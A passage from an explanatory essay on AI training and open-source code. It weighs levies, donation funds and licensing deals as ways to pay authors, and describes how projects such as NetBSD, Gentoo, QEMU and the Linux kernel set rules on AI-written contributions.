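Many European countries add a small charge to the price of copiers, phones or storage devices, and collecting societies pass the money to authors. Governments adopted these levies because nobody could license every private copy. An AI levy would apply the same idea to training by taking a share of developers' revenue. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a similar scheme, in which developers could train on any work they had lawful access to, authors could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties once a product earned money.

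The main difficulty is dividing the money. If coding tools brought in $10 billion of revenue, a 1% levy would raise $100 million. GitHub reported more than 180 million developers in 2025, so an equal split would give each of them about 56 cents. The same sum would give 1,000 widely used projects $100,000 each, enough to pay a maintainer in many countries, but Lind would probably get nothing. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024), in *The Value of Open Source Software*, estimated that 5% of developers created 96% of the value that users get from open source. A levy could therefore support the software that most people depend on or send every author a token payment, but it can't do both well.

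Funds can support open-source projects without anyone having to work out whose code a model used. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for work on important open-source components with public money. Companies that join the Open Source Pledge, which Sentry started, promise to give at least $2,000 a year for each developer they employ. In January 2026 Anthropic committed $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which supports the Python language. These payments go to projects that need money, and a fund of this kind could have helped Tailwind when a credit rule could not. But donors can stop whenever they like, and they tend to choose projects they already know or use.

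Licensing deals usually pay whoever controls access to the material. In 2024 Stack Overflow agreed to supply OpenAI with its users' answers, and some users tried to delete their answers in protest. Authors who publish their code openly have even less to bargain with, because anyone can already download it for free. Those who sell exceptions to copyleft terms could in principle sell a training licence too, but an AI developer would buy one only if it doubted its fair-use defence. The British government noted that the licensing market was growing and proposed not to intervene in it. It also plans a Creative Content Exchange to improve access to valuable datasets, which is of little use to authors whose code is already accessible.

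### Projects that refuse AI-written code

Some open-source projects, unable to keep their code out of training data, have written their own rules on accepting AI-generated code. Since May 2024, NetBSD, a free operating system, has treated code from a language model as "presumed to be tainted" and accepted it only with written approval from its core team. Gentoo, a version of Linux, had banned AI-generated contributions a month earlier, citing copyright, quality and ethics.

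QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, banned AI-generated contributions in June 2025. Its contributors must sign a statement that they have the right to submit their code under the project's licence, and the maintainers adopted the ban because they concluded that nobody could honestly sign this for AI output while the legal status of that output remained unsettled.

The evidence on copying partly supports these bans. Any one developer rarely gets copied code from an AI model, but a large project that accepted AI code from hundreds of people could expect some copied passages, and would have to find and replace them if an author complained. However, reviewers can't reliably recognise AI-written code, so the bans mainly stop honest contributors. People also copied code from websites without checking its licence long before language models existed, and projects managed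 that risk by trusting the contributor's signature.

Ownership is a separate worry for copyleft projects, because code that a model wrote alone may have no copyright to enforce. Britain is an exception because it protects works that a computer generates without a human author, but the government proposed in its March report to end that protection.

The Linux kernel's developers allow AI tools, but only a person may sign the statement certifying the right to submit the code, and that person takes responsibility for licence compliance. Contributors should name the tool they used in a line that begins "Assisted-by". This line doesn't change whether the code infringes copyright, but if a court ever rules against a particular model, maintainers can find the contributions that name it.
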